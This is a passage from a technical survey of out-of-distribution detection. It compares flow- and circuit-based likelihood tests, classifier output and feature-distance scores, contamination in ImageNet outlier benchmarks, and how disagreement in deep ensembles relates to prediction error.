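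With the CIFAR-10 flow, SITN reached an AUROC of 0.946 against house numbers and 0.671 against faces. With the CelebA flow, it reached 0.986 against house numbers and 0.910 against CIFAR-10, the pairs on which the complexity correction had failed. On CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, it averaged 0.85, compared with 0.59 for the likelihood and 0.69 for typicality, but it reached only 0.60 on altered contrast and 0.64 on fog. These corruptions are covariate shifts, so the AUROC here measures how well SITN detects altered images, many of which a classifier may still label correctly.

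SITN's statistics test only necessary conditions, so a foreign image will pass if its z looks like noise in both respects. The flow also fails to turn large areas of constant background into proper noise, even in CIFAR-10 images, and SITN wrongly flags some of those. More fundamentally, applying Le Lan and Dinh's exchange of inlier and outlier to z gives another perfect flow, under which the test would swap its results for the two images. SITN's success therefore depends on which of the many possible flows training produces, and the theory does not determine that.

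Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, work on the entropy term. If foreign inputs score well because they are simple, adding noise should make them score badly. With flows trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, they added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to house numbers alone, and the AUROC rose to nearly 1 once σ exceeded about 0.01. They also prove that in d dimensions the expected log-density of in-distribution inputs exceeds that of the noisy foreign inputs by at least

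(d/2) · log(e^{2H(Q)/d} + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL(P‖P_θ),

where P is the training distribution. The bound grows with σ.

In use, nobody knows which inputs are foreign and should receive the noise, so Kim and Yoon's method, SPEM, sets the amount of noise by how closely each input resembles the training images. It uses a separate network, already trained on a large image collection, to compute features of the input, and compares them with stored features of the training images. SPEM then adds noise of standard deviation (1 − λ)α, where λ is the highest cosine similarity and α is a constant, before computing the flow's likelihood. Kim and Yoon report that this restored the expected order on ten pairs of datasets, with foreign inputs receiving lower likelihoods than familiar ones.

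They also tried giving the flow the noise alone, without the image, and the results were about as good. They took this as evidence that entropy affects the likelihood far more than content does. The result also suggests that the flow contributes little to the detection, because a flow given only noise can measure only the noise's strength, which the similarity λ has already determined. If so, SPEM depends on how well the separate network's features distinguish the foreign inputs from the training data.

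A third approach replaces the flow with a probabilistic circuit, which builds a distribution over many variables from sums and products of simple ones. Each node of the circuit is itself a distribution over some of the variables, and the top node, or root, gives p(x). In *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan collect the likelihoods at many nodes into a vector. For a batch of T inputs, they measure the distance between the batch's average vector and the average μ_P that the circuit itself implies. They can compute μ_P and the covariance matrix Σ_P exactly from the circuit, which yields an approximate threshold without any held-out data:

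τ = √( tr(Σ_P)/T + (z/T) · √(2 tr(Σ_P²)) ),

where tr is the trace of a matrix and z is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

The method assumes discrete variables and a batch whose members all come from one source. On five tabular datasets, with one class treated as familiar and the others as foreign, it detected 98.7% of foreign batches of 100, compared with 54.2% for the root's likelihood. It was useless for single inputs, detecting 4.0% of the foreign ones while wrongly flagging 3.7% of the familiar ones. The method also tests inputs against the circuit, which only approximates the data, and large batches make the circuit's errors detectable. On full-size MNIST digits, it therefore rejected 82.3% of familiar batches of 1,000.

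### Tabular data and text

The tabular experiments give some idea of whether the inversion occurs outside images. The root's likelihood was a weak detector there. At batches of 100, its detection rate averaged 0.542 with a standard deviation of 0.45, so it must have been close to 1 for some pairs of classes and close to 0 for others. Inversion is probably not the main reason for the misses, because a typicality test, which would catch foreign data with unusually high likelihoods, did only a little better, at 0.608. In most of the missed pairs, the two classes presumably had similar likelihoods. Bhumika K and colleagues do not report which class of each pair had the higher likelihood.

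For text, the usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average −log probability that a language model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word). The entropy identity holds for discrete as well as continuous data, so an inversion is possible in principle. Suppose a text source picks each token independently, choosing "the" with probability 0.2 and each of 80 other words with probability 0.01. A perfect model of this source gives its ordinary text a perplexity of about 55. A page containing only "the" has a perplexity of 5, although the source would practically never produce it. Real language models predict each token from those before it, which probably lowers the perplexity of repetitive text further. The example shows that a perfect model can rank such a page as more familiar than its own training text, but not how often this happens with foreign documents in practice.

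The argument from coordinates needs adjusting for text, because relabelling discrete items does not change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh point out that someone makes an arbitrary choice earlier, when deciding which inputs count as the same item. A designer who splits text into tokens differently, or treats "ran" and "running" as one word, changes the probabilities and can change which of two documents looks more unusual.

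## Scores from the analyser's own outputs and features

A density estimate requires a second model just to describe the inputs. Most detectors in practical use instead compute a score from numbers that a trained classifier already produces. This is because, as Müller and Hein (2025) explain in *Mahalanobis++*, the best classifiers are first trained on very large datasets, some of them private, so few users could retrain one to add a signal.

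In such a classifier, a feature extractor turns the input x into a list of features φ(x), often about a thousand numbers, and a final linear layer turns the features into one logit per class, z_k = w_k · φ(x) + b_k. Output scores use the logits, while feature distances use φ(x). Inputs with different features can have the same logits, because the final layer discards whatever does not help to separate the classes.

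### Output scores

The usual baseline, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, is the softmax score 1 − max_k p_k(x). It depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose one image has the logits 9, 5 and 4, and another has 4, 0 and −1. The largest probability is the same for both:

exp(9) / (exp(9) + exp(5) + exp(4)) = exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(0) + exp(−1)) = 0.976.

Both images therefore score 0.024, although every class has much weaker support in the image with the lower logits. The maximum-logit score, −max_k z_k, keeps that information. It is −9 for one image and −4 for the other, and the higher value is the more suspicious. The energy score,

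s(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k),

is −9.02 and −4.02. The sum in it is the denominator of the softmax.

Energy and maximum logit give similar values when one class dominates, but energy treats ambiguity differently from softmax. An image of a cat sitting on a truck might have the logits 9, 9 and 0. Its largest probability would be 0.5, so its softmax score would be high. Its energy would be −9.69, which is lower than that of either image above and would mark it as very familiar.

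### Feature distances

To compute the Mahalanobis score, one first averages the features of the training images in each class c, which gives a mean μ_c. One then subtracts from every training image's features the mean of its class and computes a single covariance matrix Σ from all the differences. The score of a new input is its squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured relative to the usual variation:

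s(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

Take a made-up classifier of cats and trucks with only two features. The cats' mean is (0, 0) and the trucks' is (6, 0). Within each class the features are uncorrelated, with variance 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Input A has the features (2, 0) and input B has (0, 2). Both lie two units from the cats' mean, but their scores differ greatly:

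s(A) = 2²/4 + 0²/0.25 = 1

s(B) = 0²/4 + 2²/0.25 = 16

The trucks' mean is further away from both, so it does not affect the minimum. B is suspicious because cats and trucks both vary little in the second feature.

The softmax score ranks the same two inputs in the opposite order. If the classes are Gaussian and equally common, the best final layer gives "cat" a logit of 0 and "truck" a logit of 1.5x₁ − 4.5, where x₁ is the first feature. The second feature has no effect because it does not help tell cats from trucks. The softmax then gives "cat" a probability of 0.82 for input A and 0.99 for input B, so their softmax scores are 0.18 and 0.01.

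The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the new input's feature vector to the k-th closest feature vector among the training images, with all vectors usually scaled to length 1. It makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. Using k larger than 1 prevents a single odd training image from making a foreign input look familiar.

The Mahalanobis score depends more on its assumptions, which are that the feature vectors in each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share the same covariance. Müller and Hein tested it on NINCO, a hand-checked set of foreign photographs. Its FPR@95 was 31.3% with one transformer network and 58.2% with SwinV2-B, a more accurate classifier. They traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. Under the score's assumptions, vectors with a thousand dimensions would have nearly equal lengths within a class, but SwinV2-B's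 lengths varied widely both within and across classes. Inputs with short feature vectors received low scores whatever they showed.

A plain black image causes little activation in a network and so tends to have a short feature vector. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) found that with one convolutional network, the Mahalanobis score accepted every all-black, all-white and all-grey image, while the softmax score rejected them all. A camera fault could easily produce such images. *Mahalanobis++* addresses this by first dividing each feature vector by its length. This cut SwinV2-B's error on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. It also reduced the number of synthetic image types on which SwinV2-B failed from ten out of 17 to none.

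### Label uncertainty and foreign origin

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas cannot solve the underlying problem, which is that neither output scores nor feature distances measure the probability that an input came from another distribution. Output scores measure how unsure a classifier is about which of its labels to assign, and feature distances measure how unusual its internal representation of the input is. A classifier is trained only to separate its own classes, so it may never learn the features that would identify an input from another distribution.

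Li and colleagues tested scores on familiar images whose labels were uncertain. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects that have labels of their own, and human annotators had already identified these photographs. Classifiers were much less certain about them than about other familiar images. The AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD, a hand-checked set of photographs from categories outside ImageNet's usual 1,000, was only about 0.6. Energy did little better than softmax, even though it tolerated ambiguity in the example above.

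An analyser can also make the opposite error and answer confidently when the input is foreign. A small network that had learned only cars and trucks labelled many dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. On a larger scale, Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-OOD, Textures (pictures of surface patterns) and iNaturalist (pictures of wild species). The softmax score's FPR@95 averaged 66.5%, and maximum logit, energy and entropy also averaged over 60%, so all four scores let most of the foreign images through on average.

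The text test used BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI collection to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BART was right on 96.3% of familiar pairs. A check based on its output scores accepted about 95% of pairs from SNLI, a set of image captions, and more than 80% of those from QNLI, a set of questions and Wikipedia sentences.

The clearest example of feature distances failing is the network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, whose Mahalanobis score barely detected dogs as outside those classes. Poor training does not explain the failure, because the network was 95% accurate on its three classes.

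Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so the change between them is a covariate shift, and BART may judge many of the SNLI captions correctly. Accepting those captions is a fault only if the aim is to detect which dataset an input came from. Li and colleagues also report that output scores performed about as well as chance on the "striped" category of Textures. Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that pictures in this category often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so some of the confident answers may have been right. Neither objection applies to ImageNet-OOD, which generally had the highest error rates of the three image sets.

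### Features that cannot separate, and features that add noise

Li and colleagues then tried to separate the Mahalanobis score's errors by cause. They trained a linear classifier, which they call the oracle, on the features of both familiar and foreign images and measured its AUROC on held-out images. Real detectors have no examples of the inputs they must detect, so they treat the oracle's AUROC as an estimate of the best that any method could do with those features. They call the gap between this AUROC and 1 irreducible error from indistinguishable features.

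To measure the harm from irrelevant features, they ran principal component analysis on the familiar and foreign features together, to find the directions in which the features varied most. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best Mahalanobis AUROC. This raised the AUROC by an average of more than 10 points across four ImageNet classifiers. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the ordinary Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

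Irrelevant features can hide a clear difference between familiar and foreign inputs. Suppose familiar inputs follow a standard Gaussian, and foreign inputs differ only in one feature, which is shifted by three standard deviations. The squared distance from the mean, computed from that feature alone, has an AUROC of 0.97. Each additional feature adds a random amount, with mean 1 and variance 2, to every input's squared distance. With 32 features, including the shifted one, the AUROC falls to about 0.76. With 1,024 features, familiar inputs have an average squared distance of 1,024 with a standard deviation of 45, foreign inputs average only 9 more, and the AUROC is about 0.56. A linear classifier trained on enough examples of both groups would reach 0.98 with all 1,024 features by relying mainly on the shifted one.

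Which directions are useful depends on the foreign inputs. When Li and colleagues kept the 32 directions that were best at detecting ImageNet-OOD, detection of Textures and iNaturalist got worse. A designer who doesn't know what foreign inputs to expect therefore cannot choose the directions in advance.

The word "irreducible" is slightly too strong, because the oracle is linear. If foreign features had the same mean as familiar ones but a wider spread, a linear classifier would do no better than chance, while a distance-based score would detect many of them. The oracle also uses only the last layer before the logits, and earlier layers may retain more information. These objections apply to the share of error attributed to indistinguishable features, but not to the improvement from selecting directions, which Li and colleagues measured directly.

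*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a similar gap for another kind of detector. This detector records how a network's representation of an input changes when parts of the network are disabled. In 19 settings, a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs used these records to separate the two with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector fitted to familiar data alone matched the classifier. Balachandran's detector was also no real improvement on the plain Mahalanobis score.

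Combining output-based and feature-based scores helps only sometimes. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised softmax score. With some classifiers, the sum detected Textures images better than either score alone, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. If a dog's features coincide with a cat's, its logits do too, so combining the scores cannot distinguish them.

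### What broader training changes

A classifier trained on more categories needs more features to tell them apart, and some of these features may also reveal inputs that belong to none of the categories. Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five foreign datasets. The table gives the FPR@95 in per cent, averaged over the five. The middle columns compare two versions of ConvNeXt V2-B, one of which was also trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 categories, including the usual 1,000. The last column shows EVA02-L, which had the lowest error in the study.

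| Score | Average of 44 networks | ConvNeXt V2-B, without ImageNet-21k | ConvNeXt V2-B, with ImageNet-21k | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 52.7 | 58.8 | 36.5 | 27.0 |
| Maximum logit | 49.0 | 59.5 | 29.0 | 24.3 |
| Energy | 53.0 | 70.8 | 27.2 | 22.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 48.9 | 53.4 | 31.2 | 25.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 46.3 | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| Mahalanobis, scaled features | 34.9 | 37.5 | 21.0 | 17.7 |

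The choice of network matters at least as much as the choice of score. Training on ImageNet-21k cut the energy score's error by more than half, and the softmax score with EVA02-L did better than the best score with the narrowly trained ConvNeXt. Averages over many classifiers, including the 66.5% from Li and colleagues, therefore depend heavily on which classifiers they include.

Li and colleagues accept that broad pre-training generally helps, but argue that it does not remove the mismatch. They tested twelve networks of increasing size on ImageNet-OOD. The largest, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, was trained on a huge collection of internet images, yet the irreducible error of its features, as measured by the oracle, was still above 5%. At every size, the best of six detection scores performed well below the oracle. Using knowledge of the outsiders to select feature directions closed much of that gap.

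Part of the gain from ImageNet-21k may come from overlap between the training and test categories. The photographs in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21k, so a network trained on all of ImageNet-21k's categories has already learned the supposedly unfamiliar ones from labelled examples. Li and colleagues saw a sudden rise in AUROC for such networks with almost no change in accuracy, and they attribute it to this overlap. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for the same effect in NINCO by comparing categories that overlap with ImageNet-21k and categories that do not. Pre-training changed detection about equally for both groups, which suggests that the features also help with categories absent from pre-training. The two studies used different foreign images, so both findings may hold for their own data.

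More data does not always help detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that several networks pre-trained on captioned images were among the most accurate in their study but detected outsiders less well than networks trained on ImageNet-21k.

### Training on examples of outsiders

If the trouble is that the classifier has never had to recognise an outsider, one might train it on some. Outlier exposure does so by adding a second term to the training loss:

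L = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α · E_out[ℓ(f(x′), u)].

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for probabilities that differ from the target. The target is the label y for a familiar image x, and for an outsider x′ it is u, which gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, the penalty for an outsider is lowest, at 2.30, when the network assigns each class a probability of 0.1. It rises to 6.12 if the network assigns one class a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly. The constant α weights the second term.

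Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5, using small photographs from 597 other categories as outsiders. Detection improved on most of the semantic shifts they tested, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs. The training also lowered the classifier's accuracy on familiar images, and lowered it by over 10% under covariate shift. The covariate shifts included blurred and noisy versions of the test images and photographs of the same categories from other collections.

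The loss of accuracy is plausible because the second term trains the network to spread its probability over all classes for a wide range of unusual images, and a blurred photograph of a ship is also unusual. Li and colleagues conclude that designers must decide whether a classifier should cope with altered inputs or flag them. For scans from a new hospital, designers would usually prefer it to cope.

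Adding an extra class for out-of-scope inputs has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class because they resemble cups, but it did not reliably do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Because similarity matters so much, a test of outlier exposure means little if the training and test outliers share categories. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *OpenOOD v1.5* that the first version of their benchmark had this flaw, which turned the task into ordinary classification. The later version keeps the categories separate. It also reserves a separate set of outlier images for tuning the detectors, whereas many earlier papers tuned theirs on the test images.

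### Familiar objects in the foreign test sets

Comparisons on ImageNet had a more widespread flaw. Researchers built test sets of supposedly unfamiliar images from categories whose names were not among ImageNet's 1,000, but the pictures often contained ImageNet objects anyway. Some categories overlapped, such as "hayfield" in the Places collection and "hay" in ImageNet. Other pictures included a familiar object incidentally, such as a plate in a photo of a table knife.

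Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) later tested 21 scores with the EVA02-L network. For each set, the table shows the share of inspected images found to contain ImageNet objects and, in the last column, the FPR@95 of the best-performing score.

| Test set | Images with ImageNet objects | Best FPR@95 |
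|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 13.8% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% |
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% |

With some exceptions, the sets that look hardest have the most familiar content. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images with ImageNet objects from the eleven sets. In the later test, the remaining images together had an FPR@95 of 12.2%, compared with an average of about 23% for the full sets. The removal does not account for the whole difference, because the cleaned collection also has a larger share of images from the easier sets.

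The contamination also favoured weak detectors over strong ones. One photograph shows an unknown species of bat in front of some oranges. A strong classifier recognised the oranges with high confidence, which the evaluation counted as an error. A weaker one classified the bat as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which the evaluation counted as a successful detection. Cleaning the Species set lowered the FPR@95 of the softmax score by 25.6 points and that of the Mahalanobis score by 33.2, so the original set had understated the Mahalanobis score's advantage. More than 85% of one strong detector's apparent errors on Species were images that contained familiar objects.

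NINCO, the replacement, has 5,879 images in 64 categories, and Bitterwolf and colleagues examined each image themselves. Feature-based scores generally beat softmax on it when the network was trained on ImageNet-21k, but few scores beat softmax consistently across networks. Some categories remained very hard. The best detector accepted 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals and 84% of those of doughnuts. The classifier often mistook the fur seals for sea lions, and it mistook the doughnuts for bagels. A similar transformer trained on all of ImageNet-21k's categories labelled 92% of the fur seals correctly. The photographs therefore contained enough information to tell the animals apart, and a network could use it when its training labels separated them, which fits Li and colleagues' account.

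The correction has spread slowly. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, a 2025 survey, still describes Places and Textures as rigorously filtered to exclude ImageNet classes.

Balachandran found a different kind of contamination in a test on scanned documents. To make a hard near-OOD test, he had labelled memos as foreign, although they were in both the network's training data and the detector's familiar data. The detector correctly treated memos as familiar, and its AUROC was 0.326. When he retrained the network without memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911. He then checked 24 standard pairs of familiar and foreign datasets for signs of the same mistake. The check flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and he attributes that to the pair being hard to separate rather than mislabelled.

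### Results on OpenOOD and harder tests

OpenOOD v1.5 compares nearly 40 methods on ImageNet, and Zhang and colleagues report that none performs best on every dataset. The benchmark's near-OOD group consists of NINCO and SSB-hard, so the contamination of SSB-hard still affects the averages. The researchers also assigned datasets to the near and far groups by how well existing detectors did on them, because ImageNet's 1,000 varied categories leave no clear way to judge nearness by meaning. Good results on the far group are therefore partly due to this selection.

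The benchmark also includes a "full-spectrum" test, which adds covariate-shifted images to the familiar group, so a detector must accept a blurred dog but still reject an unknown animal. Zhang and colleagues found that every current approach had serious difficulty with this. The test is more realistic for a user who cares about competence, because a classifier may well label the blurred dog correctly.

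Later comparisons have not produced a clear winner either. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that its own method is the only one to rank in the top three on every OpenOOD benchmark it used, so each established score misses the top three on at least one of them. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds medical and industrial images. Its researchers searched for new settings for each method that needed them, because most methods had been developed and tuned on natural photographs. A ranking on ImageNet may therefore be a poor guide to which score suits an analyser of medical scans.

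Rozumnyi and colleagues built a harder test from ImageNet's own validation images. An earlier project had reviewed all 50,000 and assigned none of the 1,000 labels to 2,597 of them. Annotators re-examined these and found 655 that show something definite that ImageNet does not cover. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, originally labelled "electric ray". These images were collected in the same way as the familiar ones, so a detector cannot rely on differences in source or image quality.

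With EVA02-L and the best of the 21 scores for each test set, the FPR@95 was 16.9% on NINCO, 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD and 65.0% on the new images. On the new images, the best score's FPR@95 fell only from 80.2% with ResNet-50, which has about 26 million parameters, to 64.4% with DINOv3-7B, which has 6.7 billion. The test is deliberately extreme, because every image in it had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet.

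Rozumnyi and colleagues also tried vision-language models, which measure the similarity a(x, t) between an image x and a piece of text t. Given the names t_c of the familiar classes and a list of names n_m for possible outsiders, the score is the familiar share of the total similarity:

Σ_c a(x, t_c) / (Σ_c a(x, t_c) + Σ_m a(x, n_m)).

A low share marks the image as an outsider. With the SigLIP2-g model and a list of dictionary words unlike any ImageNet class, the FPR@95 was 68.9%. Using a list of close relatives of each class, written by a large language model, lowered it to 51.3%, and supplying the outsiders' true names lowered it to 6.0%. As in the oracle test by Li and colleagues, the model's features were nearly enough to separate the groups, but the detector lacked information about what the outsiders would be.

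### Using the scores to predict errors

Many users want to be warned about wrong answers and care little where an input came from. For them, uncertainty about the label is close to the right quantity to measure. For example, a photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse is in-distribution, but a classifier that must name one object may well name the one that isn't the official label, so flagging the image is reasonable. This may be why the plain softmax score detected errors so well in the comparisons by Jaeger and colleagues and by Shin and Kim.

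The criticism by Li and colleagues then applies much less to ambiguous familiar images, but it still applies to confident answers to foreign ones. When the car-and-truck network labels a dog "truck", the input is foreign and the answer is wrong. If the dog's softmax score matches that of a typical truck, any threshold that rejects the dog will also reject many real trucks. A feature distance could separate them only if the network represents dogs and trucks differently, which training on cars and trucks alone does not ensure.

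## Ensemble disagreement: comparing several models on the same input

The car-and-truck classifier's training did not determine how it should label dogs. A second network, trained on the same pictures from a different random start, might therefore answer "car" where the first confidently answers "truck". An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, and disagreement among its members can help indicate whether an input is in-distribution. This assumes that members agree where the training data determine the answer and differ elsewhere.

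### How a deep ensemble works

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes what is now the standard method. Several networks, five by default, are trained with the same architecture on the same data, but each starts from different random weights and receives the training examples in a different random order. A neural network's training loss has many local minima, so this randomness is enough to lead the networks to different solutions. If the loss had a single minimum, as in logistic regression, the networks would end up nearly identical and would rarely disagree.

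Some older ensembles also varied the data. In bagging, each member trains on N examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the N available. Such a sample contains any given example with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 63% when N is large. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, probably because each network had fewer distinct examples to learn from.

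For classification, the ensemble averages its members' probabilities:

p̄(x) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(x).

For regression, each member outputs a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m². If μ* is the average of the means, the combined variance is

σ*² = (1/M) Σ_m σ_m² + (1/M) Σ_m (μ_m − μ*)².

Suppose two members predict 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1. The ensemble then predicts 12 with a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. The 1 is the noise that each member predicts in the data, and the 4 comes from their disagreement. A common shortcut is to train networks that don't output a variance and use only the spread of their predictions. On a toy problem with 20 training points, this gave worse uncertainty estimates than networks that also output a variance.

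Five networks need about five times as much computation and storage as one, although they can be trained in parallel. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that requires training and storing only one network, which it runs several times with randomly chosen units switched off. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues report that deep ensembles matched or outperformed Monte Carlo dropout.

### Separating ambiguity from disagreement

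The entropy of a set of probabilities, H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k, measures in bits how undecided they are. The entropy of the ensemble's average splits exactly into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + I.

The first part is the average entropy of the members. The second, I, is the mutual information between the answer and the member, which is the average number of bits one would learn about the answer from knowing which member gave it. It is zero only if all members give the same probabilities, and it cannot exceed log₂ M, or 2.32 bits for five members. Researchers usually treat the members' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and I as epistemic uncertainty.

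The table shows the split for an ensemble of two networks that classify an input as "diseased" or "healthy". A network that gives probabilities of 99% and 1% has an entropy of −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 = 0.08 bits.

| First network | Second network | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
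| 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The undecided pair and the opposed pair both average 50/50, so no score computed from the average can distinguish them. The split, however, separates a blurred scan that leaves both networks undecided from a scan to which they confidently give opposite labels.

When both networks output 99/1, the scan may be an easy one from the familiar clinic. But the outputs would be the same if the patient had an unfamiliar condition that both networks misclassified as the familiar disease. No calculation on these outputs can distinguish the two cases, so an ensemble gives no warning when its members make the same confident mistake.

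### Does disagreement add to one network's uncertainty?

Disagreement does tend to be higher on shifted inputs. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether this is extra information or whether the members' individual uncertainty already accounts for it. They used a split like the one above, but with U(p) = 1 − Σ_k p_k² in place of entropy:

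U(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m U(p_m) + Var,

where Var is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. For the opposed pair in the table, this gives 0.50 = 0.02 + 0.48.

Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members. The shifted images came from newly collected versions of the test sets, from another source with the same categories, and from artificial corruption such as blur and fog. As expected, the variance between members' predictions was higher on the shifted images. But when they compared familiar and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, the variance was almost the same. The remaining differences were only a few percentage points or were not statistically significant. The shifted images thus produced more disagreement because each network's own predictions were uncertain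 on more of them.

Var also equals the members' average Brier score minus the ensemble's Brier score, whichever class is the true one. The Brier score of a prediction is the squared distance between its probabilities and the right answer, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The opposed pair have Brier scores of 0.0002 and 1.9602, which average 0.98, while the ensemble's 50/50 prediction scores 0.50, so averaging improves the score by 0.48. Disagreement therefore measures how much averaging helps on an image, not the chance that the averaged answer is wrong.

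Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that performed about as well on CIFAR-10. Their improvements over a single ResNet-18 were strongly correlated image by image, meaning that the wider network helped on much the same images as the ensemble. Ensembles also had no special robustness, since their accuracy and calibration on shifted images were what one would predict for a single network with the same performance on familiar images.

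All of these shifted images belong to categories the networks had learned, so the experiments test covariate shift but not semantic shift. The variance adds little to the members' own uncertainty for detecting covariate shift, but the split may still help decide what to do with a flagged input. If the individual members are uncertain, a clearer scan may help, and if their predictions conflict, more training examples may help.

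### Why members agree on wrong answers

Members trained on the same data can learn the same accidental rule. If every truck in the training pictures is on a road and every car is in a car park, each network may learn to identify trucks by the road. They may then all classify a dog on a road as a truck.

Randomness in training only partly offsets this. Suppose 90% of the networks this training procedure could produce would label a certain dog "truck". Five of them would then all agree with probability 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵ = 0.59. Training 50 networks would give a better estimate of the 90% but wouldn't change that proportion. A guarantee based on unanimity would also need the full set of models consistent with the data, and even fifty networks are far from that.

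A shared architecture can also make members extrapolate in the same way. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function (plus a constant) in each. The outermost regions extend without limit, so beyond the training data the output eventually continues in a straight line.

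Suppose the true curve is 1/r² and the training data stop at r = 2, where the curve has a height of 0.25 and a slope of −0.25. Three networks all have the correct height at that point, with slopes of −0.24, −0.25 and −0.26. If they continue in straight lines, they predict −0.23, −0.25 and −0.27 at r = 4, where the true value is 0.06. The average prediction is wrong by 0.31, but the standard deviation of the three is only 0.016. Their predictions are close because the same data fixed their slopes at r = 2.

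Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained ensembles on this same function, 1/r², with points in the plane as inputs and r as the distance from the centre. For each test they report the ensemble's error and the ratio of its disagreement to that error. At distances outside the training range, an ordinary ensemble had an error of 2.42 and a ratio of 0.09, so its error was about eleven times its disagreement.

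They also built an ensemble that computes r exactly from the coordinates and learns only how the function depends on r. At new angles within the familiar range of distances, its error was 0.046 and its ratio was 1.85, so its spread exceeded its error. At new distances, its error was 4.88, worse than the ordinary ensemble's, and its disagreement was still unreliable. Computing r exactly helped only at the new angles, which required no extrapolation in r.

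A ratio of 0.09 shows that the spread is a very poor error bar, but the spread could still work as a flag. The figures imply a spread of roughly 0.2 at the new distances. If the spread on familiar inputs were 0.01, a threshold between the two would catch nearly all of the foreign inputs. The ratio doesn't show whether such a flag would work, because it compares the spread with the error on the same inputs, not with the spread on familiar inputs.

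A further test by Rocha and colleagues does compare disagreement across groups of inputs. They trained six networks on sin(x² + y²) within a narrow band of distances from the origin and tested them further out. Because the function repeats, someone who knew the rule could work out 56.3% of the new values from the part of the curve in the training data. The ensemble's average error was over 4 both on these inputs and on the rest, although the function only ranges from −1 to 1. The networks disagreed more on the inputs whose values could be worked out, so using disagreement to flag the other inputs gave an AUROC of 0.33, worse than the 0.5 expected from chance.

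Rocha and colleagues count a warning on the settled inputs as a false alarm, because a program that searched for a formula found the rule and computed those values almost exactly. But the ensemble was badly wrong on those inputs, so for its users the warning would be correct. The result shows that disagreement cannot reveal what a better model could have learned from the same data, which is a separate question from whether the ensemble itself is competent.

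These results come from one preprint and concern functions of two variables. Its analysis of extrapolation covers networks with unbounded outputs, whereas a classifier's probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. But earlier work by Hein and colleagues, which the preprint cites, showed that ReLU classifiers have a related problem, in that they can become arbitrarily confident far from their data. As an input moves away in a fixed direction, the logits grow linearly, and the class whose logit grows fastest gets nearly all the probability. Each of five ensemble members then in effect votes for a single class. Their disagreement is 0.97 bits if the vote is three to two, 0.72 bits if it is four to one, and zero if they are unanimous, however strange the input is.

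### More training data can reduce disagreement everywhere

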